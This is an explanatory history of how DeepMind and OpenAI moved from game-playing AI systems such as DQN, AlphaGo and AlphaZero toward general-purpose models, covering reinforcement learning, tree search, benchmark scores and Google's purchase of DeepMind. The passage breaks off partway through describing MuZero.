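# How DeepMind and OpenAI moved from game-playing systems to general-purpose models

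## What "specialist" and "generalist" mean, and what the two labs set out to build

DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the leading companies in artificial intelligence (AI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI started in December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its backers. Between 2013 and 2020, both labs became known for systems that each did one thing very well, such as playing the board game Go. As of 2026, most of their effort goes into general models, Gemini at Google DeepMind and GPT at OpenAI, which write, program, answer questions and interpret images. Both labs wanted to build general intelligence from the start, and the move from games to general models changed how they pursued that goal.

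A *specialist* is a trained system that does one task or one narrow family of tasks. A *generalist* is one trained system, with a single set of internal settings, that does many different kinds of tasks. A *general algorithm* is a learning method that works on many tasks but may have to start over on each. People often confuse the last two, but a general algorithm run on ten tasks can easily produce ten specialists.

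DeepMind's AlphaZero shows the difference. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one learning method with nearly identical settings to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and produced a superhuman player of each. But they trained "a separate instance" for each game, starting from random numbers each time.

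AlphaZero's training method works for chess, shogi and Go, but no single network it produced plays all three. The chess and Go networks have different outputs. A chess move means picking up a piece from one of 64 squares and moving it in one of 73 ways, so the chess network has 4,672 outputs. A Go move means placing a stone on one of 361 points or passing, so the Go network has 362. None of the chess network's outputs represents placing a stone on a Go board. The networks also learn different things. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface from 2020, that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

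### How a network learns to play Go

A *neural network* is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In a Go program, the network takes a board position encoded as numbers, multiplies and combines them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers. Training repeatedly compares the output with a target and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, without anyone programming in rules for good play.

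Training often produces a *policy*, the rule by which a program picks its next action. A Go policy gives every possible move a probability, perhaps 40% for one move, 25% for another and almost zero for most of the others.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned its policy in two stages. Hassabis (2016) described them in an Oxford lecture two weeks before the match. The team first downloaded 100,000 games by strong amateurs from internet Go servers and trained a network to predict the move the human had chosen in each position. They then had the network play itself many millions of times and adjusted it according to the results. The improved policy beat the original in 80% of games.

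That second stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), or training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The program observes its surroundings, acts, and observes what follows. In Go the reward comes only at the end of the game. A single result is weak evidence about any one move, since the loser may have played many good moves, but over millions of games good moves tend to be rewarded more often than bad ones. In *self-play*, the program plays against a copy of itself, which gives it endless practice against an opponent of about the right strength. Plaat points out that the examples run from easy to hard without anyone having to arrange them.

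The two stages are now called *pretraining* and *fine-tuning*. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a large body of data, and fine-tuning then trains it further for a narrower purpose. AlphaGo's first stage was similar to pretraining, but the data came from one game, so what the network learned was useful only in Go. A *language model* is pretrained on text, learning to predict the next piece of it. Because people write about nearly everything, developers can then fine-tune the model for many different jobs. Much of the difference between a specialist and a generalist comes from that choice of data. AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, did not train on human games at all.

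*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games of self-play and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Training took nine hours and 44 million games for chess. For Go it took 34 hours and 21 million games, and it reused nothing from the chess training. With a general algorithm, each new task requires its own training compute.

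### The founding aims

Hassabis was talking about general intelligence before DeepMind formally existed. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes a talk he gave near San Francisco in August 2010 called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the labs' name for a system as capable as people across most tasks. Hassabis proposed to borrow the brain's broad methods of processing information, without writing out the rules of thought by hand or copying the brain's physical wiring. DeepMind was founded that November to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography by Mallaby that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, also describes him as pursuing AGI from early on. The title of the 2010 talk is enough to support this, even if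 later recollections can make a career look more consistent than it was.

Legg brought a definition. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter before DeepMind existed, has it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An *agent* here is anything that observes and acts. The pair also gave the idea a mathematical form, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out at length:

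Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a class E

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π is expected to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The formula adds up the agent's performance across all the environments in E, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment that needs ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less. Legg and Hutter took E to be all environments that a computer could simulate. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes that the formula still works as a measure with a smaller class of environments, which could be a collection of games.

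Nobody can calculate K exactly, so this is more a definition than a usable test. Under it, a specialist that plays chess very well but can do nothing else scores low, because chess contributes only one small term to an enormous sum. The definition also favours reinforcement learning because it measures performance by rewards. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, any more than a rat does.

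In practice, DeepMind used "general" more loosely. In his Oxford lecture, Hassabis described generality as "the same system or same set of algorithms" working across a wide range of tasks. A single system that does every task is a generalist, but a single set of algorithms may produce a new specialist for each one. DeepMind's famous results in the following years were mostly general algorithms rather than single general systems.

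OpenAI's plan had the same double character. The technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published on 20 June of that year, over the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Altman and Musk, were these:

1. Measure progress by how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". The environments would include games, robotics and language tasks, with one common format for observations and actions, so that a single agent could run in all of them.
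2. Get a physical robot, bought off the shelf, to do basic housework.
3. Build an agent that can carry out a complex task described in ordinary language, and ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous.
4. Train one agent that can solve any game in the first version of the metric.

The metric is Legg and Hutter's definition almost word for word, with the user added. The first and fourth goals require a generalist in the strict sense, a single agent that can do everything on the list. Yet OpenAI also wrote that its projects were meant to develop "general learning algorithms" along the way, which a lab can do without producing such an agent.

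OpenAI's 2016 plan treated language as one more skill for an agent to acquire, alongside housework and video games. It listed language tasks that no existing algorithm could do: hold a conversation, fully understand a document, and follow complex instructions in natural language. As of 2026, GPT models do all of them. Nothing in the plan suggests that learning to predict text might also supply ability at most of the other tasks. The press hardly noticed the language goal. Vanian (2016), in *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve*, led with the robot, which he took to be OpenAI's own design, and mentioned language only at the end. OpenAI's best-known projects of the next three years, its Dota 2 players and its robot hand, also involved games and robots.

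The aim itself has lasted. Google DeepMind still names AGI as where its work is ultimately heading.

### Why games looked like the right training ground

In Hassabis's account, DeepMind committed itself at its founding to "grounded cognition", the idea that a thinking machine needs a rich stream of sensation and action to learn from. This idea fits poorly with learning from text alone, and Hassabis had early doubts about language as a route to such a machine. Researchers who believe in grounded cognition often build robots, but it led DeepMind to games, where an agent could learn in a virtual world. DeepMind's rule was that an agent should get only what a player's senses would provide, such as the pixels on the screen. Letting an agent read the game's internal state would be cheating, and its makers would fool themselves about their progress.

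The most practical attraction of games was that they could generate as much data as a developer wanted, which mattered to a small company with little data of its own. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into ready-made reinforcement learning problems. People play these games at 60 frames a second, but the software could run them at up to 6,000, so one day of computing could produce up to a hundred days of play, before accounting for the time learning takes.

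Games also have scores, and the Atari software used the change in points from one frame to the next as the reward. Hassabis considered such measures very important and had a team working on benchmarks. A lab whose goal is decades away needs a way to tell whether this month's version is better than last month's.

Researchers who design their own tests tend to favor their own algorithms unintentionally. The programmers who wrote Atari games in the 1970s and 1980s had no algorithm to favor. Bellemare and colleagues made the same argument, and added that the games had to be varied enough to support a claim of generality and interesting enough to resemble problems that matter.

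A robot that learns by trial and error breaks things, including itself, but a program can lose a million games without damaging anything and restart after each one. The Atari software could also save a game at any moment and return to it.

Games also offer graded levels of difficulty. Some Atari games reward simple reactions, while others, like *Montezuma's Revenge*, seemed to Bellemare and colleagues to need planning far beyond any general method of the time. Go has human players at many closely spaced levels of skill, and a numerical rating scale on which, by Hassabis's figures, a player 200 to 250 points ahead wins about 80% of games. DeepMind could test its program against progressively stronger opponents, starting with other Go programs, then the European champion, then Lee Sedol.

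### The doubt about transfer

The long-standing objection is that a system that gets good at a game may be good at nothing else. Hassabis himself raised a version of this objection about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not play even noughts and crosses unless somebody reprogrammed it from scratch.

AlphaZero's chess network cannot play noughts and crosses. To make a system for a new game, DeepMind could adapt the input and output formats to the new rules and retrain for a few hours on a lot of chips, instead of relying on years of work like that of chess experts. This is a much better way to make specialists, but it isn't transfer, which would mean that learning chess made the system better at something else.

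A game can also turn out to need less intelligence than people supposed. Legg and Hutter made this point about chess three years before DeepMind was founded. Chess once seemed to demand the highest level of human thought, but computers mastered it largely through brute-force search. Any single game could have the same problem, which is a reason to use many.

But even a test on many games may not measure the right thing. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their learning methods on five Atari games and then tried them on fifty others, to catch methods that had been fitted too closely to a few examples. One method, which worked by picking out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games and much worse on the rest. This is a good check on an algorithm, but on each of the fifty games, every learning agent got 5,000 practice rounds at that game before the scoring began. The test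 therefore measured whether a *method* carried over to new games, and a lab could get the top score without any of its agents playing more than one game.

Some people close to DeepMind also had doubts. According to Futurism's summary of Hodson's anonymous sources, they saw no clear way to get from success at video games to the fundamentally new technology that AGI would need. Unnamed insiders are weak evidence for a forecast, but their worry matches the technical record.

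In 2016, the strongest argument that AlphaGo would be useful beyond Go was that its methods would transfer even if its trained networks did not. Hassabis stressed that its ingredients (deep learning, reinforcement learning and tree search, or looking ahead through possible moves) were general-purpose, and he expected to use them in health care, robotics and smart assistants. How widely the methods could be used depended on how much they relied on conditions that games provide. AlphaZero relied on these heavily. Silver and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate the positions that would follow from each move and to score finished games. Robots and assistants would have to do tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or answering a letter, that don't come with complete rules or a final score.

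## 2013–2015: One learning method for many Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described DeepMind's first famous system, the deep Q-network, or DQN. The program learned Atari 2600 games from the picture on the screen and the score. Unlike AlphaZero, which came four years later, it did not need the full rules of a game before it could start learning.

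Combining reinforcement learning with neural networks was an old idea with a poor reputation. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon about twenty years earlier, using a small network and self-play. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went badly, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to try a variety of positions. Theorists also showed that this kind of learning could make the network's estimates diverge, growing without limit instead of settling down. Most of the field turned to simpler formulas based on hand-picked features of the game.

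### From the screen to an action

An Atari screen is 210 by 160 pixels, in 128 colours. DQN's software turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84. It then stacks the last four of these pictures, because one picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network's input is therefore 28,224 numbers.

The first two layers of the network slide small filters across the pictures to pick out local patterns. A layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer has one output for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each output estimates the *value* of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. This value is usually written Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ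 is slightly less than 1.

In Pong, a table-tennis game, DeepMind found that a trained network gave every action a value of about 0.7 while the ball was far away. When the agent had to move its paddle up to reach the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because going down would lose the point. DQN picks the action with the highest value.

An agent that always chose the action it rated highest might never discover a better one, so DQN sometimes acts at random. In the 2013 experiments, all its actions were random at first, and the random share fell to 10% over the first million frames.

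### Learning from its own estimates

Nobody knows the correct value of moving left on a particular Breakout screen, so there is no answer key to train on. DQN gets around this with a consistency rule. The value of an action ought to equal the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action on the screen that follows. The training target is therefore

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

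where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there.

Suppose the network's estimate for moving left on some Breakout screen is 2.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and r = 1. On the next screen, the network's estimates are 1.5 for left, 3.0 for staying still and 2.0 for right. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The original estimate was 1.7 below the target, so training adjusts the weights to raise it a little, say to 2.2. If the game had ended on that move, there would be no next screen and the target would be 1.

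On the screen before that one, the agent made a move that earned nothing. If "left" is the best action on the next screen, the target for the earlier move has risen from 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, so some of the credit for the brick has moved back one step. After millions of updates, credit can reach moves made long before the points arrive.

In this scheme, the network is trained on targets that it helped to produce, so its estimates can diverge. DeepMind used two techniques to keep training stable.

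The 2013 version used *experience replay*. The program stores each step it plays (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory that covers the most recent million frames, and it draws 32 stored steps at random for each update. It can therefore learn from the same step many times. Because consecutive frames are nearly identical, a random sample is also much more varied than the last 32 steps. Random sampling also keeps the agent's current behavior from dominating its training. If "left" looks best at the moment, nearly all new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and a network trained only on that could get stuck.

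Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN got much worse when DeepMind switched replay off. They presented replay as an idea from neuroscience, since the hippocampus, which Hassabis had studied for his doctorate, replays recent experiences during rest. But Mnih and colleagues credited the technique to a 1993 report on robot learning by Long-Ji Lin.

The 2015 version added a *target network*, a second copy of the network used to calculate the targets. Its weights stay frozen for many updates, and then the program replaces them with the current ones. In the Breakout example, the 3.0 would come from the frozen copy. The 2013 algorithm calculated the targets with the current weights, so raising the value of "left" on one screen tended to raise the values on the next, very similar screen, which pushed the target up again. Mnih and colleagues still saw no divergence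 in their seven games, though they had no proof that the method would always converge.

Scores vary in scale from game to game, so during training DeepMind counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1. This let it use the same learning settings for every game, but the agent could no longer tell a large gain from a small one.

### The scores

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games with the same network design and settings, except for one change in Space Invaders. DQN normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the game's blinking lasers were invisible at that rate, so the team had it choose on every third.

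The last column below applies a scale that DeepMind adopted in 2015, on which random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN average | Human expert | DQN on the 2015 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
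| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human expert on three games and scored far below the expert on three others, which Mnih and colleagues thought needed strategies that play out over a longer time. The comparison with people is rough because the human figure is a median score after about two hours of practice at each game, while DQN trained on 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at normal speed. DQN's advantage over other learning programs was much clearer. It did better on every game except Space Invaders, where an evolved network with a hand-built object detector had a higher best score.

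The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, again used the same design and settings for every game, this time covering 49. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, it outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half, it exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's level, which was DeepMind's threshold for human-level play. After about 600 games of Breakout, it had found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears the bricks.

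DQN's results were so uneven that "human-level" is a generous summary. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports scores from tests that began from positions in human games. DQN scored 304 points at Breakout, compared with the human's 28, but only 157 at Frostbite, compared with 4,203. At Asteroids it scored 697, less than the 877 that came from pressing buttons at random. An average across games would hide this unevenness, because the large lead at Breakout would offset many poor results.

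The scores also depend on who did the testing. On Alien, the same source gives DQN a score of 570, while *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives 1,620. Both started games from positions reached by human players. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that researchers were evaluating Atari agents in many different ways, so small differences between published scores shouldn't carry much weight.

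### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* defeated it

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground temple. *Dueling Network Architectures* reports a human score of 4,753 points for the game. DQN and all four improved versions in the comparison scored 0, the same as random play.

Players earn no points in this game until they collect a key. To reach it, they have to climb down ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a skull, and most mistakes are fatal. An untrained DQN agent chooses randomly among 18 actions. If reaching the key took just ten particular actions in a row, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real path is much longer, though it allows some variation.

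Until the agent gets the key, r is 0 at every step, so the target is just γ times the network's own estimate of the next screen's value. Because the agent has received no reward, those estimates don't reflect any, and the update rule has no credit to pass back to earlier steps.

*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) tested a way around the scarcity of rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The agent started some of its practice from points that human players had reached, so that some attempts began closer to a reward. Its scores improved substantially, which suggests that finding the rewards was a bigger obstacle than learning from them. But the method relied on people to help with this harder part. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 succeeded at the standard set of 57 Atari games, using much more elaborate methods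 for exploring.

### A new network for every game

Mnih and colleagues wrote that their goal was "a single neural network agent" that could learn as many games as possible. They used the same design and training procedure for every game but trained a new network from random weights each time. The 2013 work produced seven trained networks, and the 2015 work produced 49. Plaat notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

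DQN is a general algorithm, but each network it trains is specialized for one game. A network that had spent days learning Pong gave DeepMind no head start on Breakout, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis themselves noted that a person new to Breakout learns it quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall.

The method's generality was still an advance. Earlier Atari programs had relied on tricks such as treating each colour as a separate kind of object. DQN learned to pick out objects from the pixels in shooting, boxing and driving games without anyone redesigning it. Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that similar technology would one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. That would have been hard with DQN alone, since planning a trip has no running score to learn from.

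### The sale to Google

DeepMind showed its Breakout-playing system at a machine-learning conference in December 2013. News that Google was buying the company came out on 26 January 2014. *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a magazine profile of Hassabis, connects the two events. It also reports that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, called DeepMind's technology one of the most exciting things he had seen in a long time at that year's TED conference.

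The Atari result clearly helped lead to Google's purchase of DeepMind, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (The Guardian, 2014) cites a report that Facebook had already tried to buy the company in December 2012, a year before the Atari paper. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes the news site Re/code, whose sources described the deal as largely a purchase of talent, led by Larry Page.

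Google never announced a price, and the reports disagree:

- Re/code put it at $400 million.
- Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it at more than $500 million.
- The Guardian began with $400 million, then changed this within the hour to £400 million, or about $650 million. The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* went through the same correction.

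Two of these figures are the same number in different currencies, so someone may have mixed up the currency signs. Google's accounts suggest a lower figure. Google (2014) reported spending about $483 million in cash on all its acquisitions in the first quarter of that year, apart from the thermostat maker Nest. A £400 million purchase would have exceeded that total. But the accounts aren't conclusive, because the filing doesn't name DeepMind and some of the price could have taken another form, such as later payments to staff.

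Hassabis's aims in the deal are known mostly from later accounts, especially Mallaby's 2026 biography. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped investing by late 2012, while salaries in the field were rising fast. According to a Substack review of the biography, Hassabis spent half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Musk, who owned a small stake, also tried to buy DeepMind, and may have helped Google's bid by boasting to Page about his investment.

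Facebook offered more than Google. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, which Musk might have struggled to pay for. This interpretation is second-hand, and recollections from 2026 may overstate how much compute mattered in 2014. Efrati's sources said at the time that Google had agreed to another condition, an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

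Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to make DeepMind independent again. According to Axios' *How DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which again draws on Mallaby's book, the investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to the attempt, and lawyers and bankers spent three years on it. It failed, and DeepMind kept a parent company that could pay for research without asking for products soon. DQN was a small network that got through 50,000 updates in about half an hour, but AlphaZero would depend on Google's chips.

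## 2016–2020: From AlphaGo to MuZero

DQN chose each action from its estimates for the current screen and never looked ahead. That is often good enough in Breakout, but in Go a move can look fine and lose the game fifty moves later, so DeepMind combined its networks with tree search. Over the next four years, it built a series of systems that depended less on built-in knowledge. AlphaGo started from human games, AlphaGo Zero learned without them, AlphaZero dropped the parts designed for Go, and MuZero learned to plan without using the rules.

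### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can check every sequence. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduces the search with two networks. A *policy network* picks out a few promising moves, so the program can mostly ignore the rest. A *value network* estimates who is winning, so the program can stop looking long before the end of the game.

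The policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. Reinforcement learning then produced a stronger network that beat it in 80% of games, but AlphaGo still used the human-trained network to propose moves because it worked better inside the search. This was presumably because people consider a variety of good moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for a single best one.

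DeepMind used the stronger network to generate games for training the value network. It had first trained the value network on human games, but the network memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same winner, so the network could learn to recognize the game without learning to judge the position. DeepMind fixed this by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game.

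*Monte Carlo tree search* ties the networks together. The program builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the current position, by running many simulations. Each one has four steps:

1. Go down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position, until reaching a position the program hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Use the policy network to give each legal move there a probability.
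3. Estimate the chance of winning from there. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end by a much simpler policy.
4. Go back up the path, adding one visit to each move along it and updating each move's average value.

The score in step 1 is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P(a) that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows.

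Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After nine simulations, the search has tried A eight times, with an average value of 0.50 (an even chance of winning), and B once, with a value of 0.40. With c = 1, the scores are:

- A: 0.50 + 0.7 × 3 / 9 = 0.73
- B: 0.40 + 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.85

The tenth simulation tries B, even though both networks score A higher, because one visit to B is so little evidence. Suppose it goes one move deeper and finds a position worth 0.80. B's average rises to 0.60, and the next simulation tries B too. If the position were worth 0.10 instead, B's average would drop to 0.25 and the search would go back to A.

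If the averages then stayed at 0.50 and 0.60, B would get about 1,340 of the first 1,600 visits. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so it would play B, even though the policy network initially favored the other move.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), and evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Combining rollouts with the value network won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of them.

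AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had larger networks and ran on 48 TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips). Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo Lee's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

DeepMind's next published version learned Go starting from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) replaced the two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and a value. It also dropped the rollouts and a set of hand-designed inputs, so the network receives only the current stone positions, those from the last few moves, and whose turn it is.

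The important change in AlphaGo Zero was that it searched during training, and its network learned to imitate the search. AlphaGo had used tree search only after training its networks. In the example above, the network gave A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search split its visits about 16% to 84%. AlphaGo Zero treated the search's split as the better answer and trained the network towards it. The improved network then made the next search better, which gave the network a better target to imitate.

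Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. In the example, the second part of the error is 1.07 while the network's probabilities are still 70% and 30%. It falls to its minimum of 0.44 when those probabilities match the search's.

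This loop requires no human games. The network's values are meaningless at first, but some random games end in wins under the scoring rules, and the values improve from those results. After three hours the program played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. It later rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then began to favor some that professionals didn't know. Surprisingly, it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

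AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of self-play training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as a sign that programs trained by trial and error can far outplay ones built on human knowledge. The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because DeepMind had changed several things at once. In a separate test with fixed training data, a more modern network design added over 600 Elo points (a standard measure of playing strength), and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

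A better comparison is with AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and rollouts. Silver and colleagues gave these ratings:

| Program | Elo rating |
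|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | 3,055 |

Master, which still used human games, had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 Elo points that separated AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, so starting from human games was clearly unnecessary, but it is harder to tell whether it did any harm. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Because that network used no reinforcement learning, the comparison provides little evidence about human games as a starting point.

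The last row shows how much search contributed. Without search, the best Go network DeepMind had trained was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero: the same method for chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge of Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and the program used this symmetry to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards and castling differs between kingside and queenside. AlphaGo Zero was also designed for games that end in a win or a loss, while most top-level chess games are draws.

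AlphaZero removed both assumptions. It also used the same search settings for all three games, except that the amount of random noise, which made it try unusual moves, depended on each game's typical number of legal moves. DeepMind still gave it the rules of each game and a network input shaped like the board.

It was not obvious that this would work in chess. For at least forty years the strongest chess programs had used a different kind of search, alpha-beta, and programs using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker. Alpha-beta assumes that each side plays its best move, so one badly misjudged position can decide the result of the search. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggested that this lets a neural network's occasional large errors cancel out.

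They played three matches of 100 games:

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days (Go) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating in chess after four hours of training and Elmo's in shogi in under two. Shogi was arguably the harder test, since it has far more possible positions than chess and captured pieces can return to play. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day run that had produced the strongest version, so it never showed that AlphaZero could beat the strongest Go program.

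Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong". It did so in three board games. Until then, a chess programmer could reasonably believe that a method covering several games had to be worse at each than a program built for one.

### The argument over Stockfish

Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had chosen, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. It searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched about 80,000. The two programs ran on such different hardware that it was unclear what would count as a fair match.

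In the 2017 match, each side had exactly one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on a machine with 4 TPUs, while Stockfish 8 had 64 processor threads and 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed. Neither program could search for moves during its opponent's turn.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to nearly all of this. He said that the version was a year old, that the memory was far too small for that many threads, and that nobody had properly tested Stockfish with so many. He also said that fixing the time at one minute per move wasted the work put into Stockfish's time management. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no book of prepared openings. AlphaZero had also won matches starting from each of the twelve most popular human openings, which partly answered this last point.

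The final paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a new 1,000-game match that addressed most of the criticism, though the two programs still ran on different hardware. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won again, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, after losing no games in the earlier match.

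DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers built an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero. It reached the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2019 and lost to a newer version of Stockfish, 50.5 to 49.5. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020 and has won every main event of that championship since. AlphaZero's method was good enough to beat a program that people had refined for years, but a specialist program that combined hand-built search with learning eventually did better.

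### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognize when a game was over. A robot has no equivalent rules for calculating exactly what will happen if it pushes a cup. DQN didn't need to be given rules, but it also couldn't plan.

MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

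- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a grid of numbers that has no fixed meaning. In Go it takes the last 8 board positions, and in Atari the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

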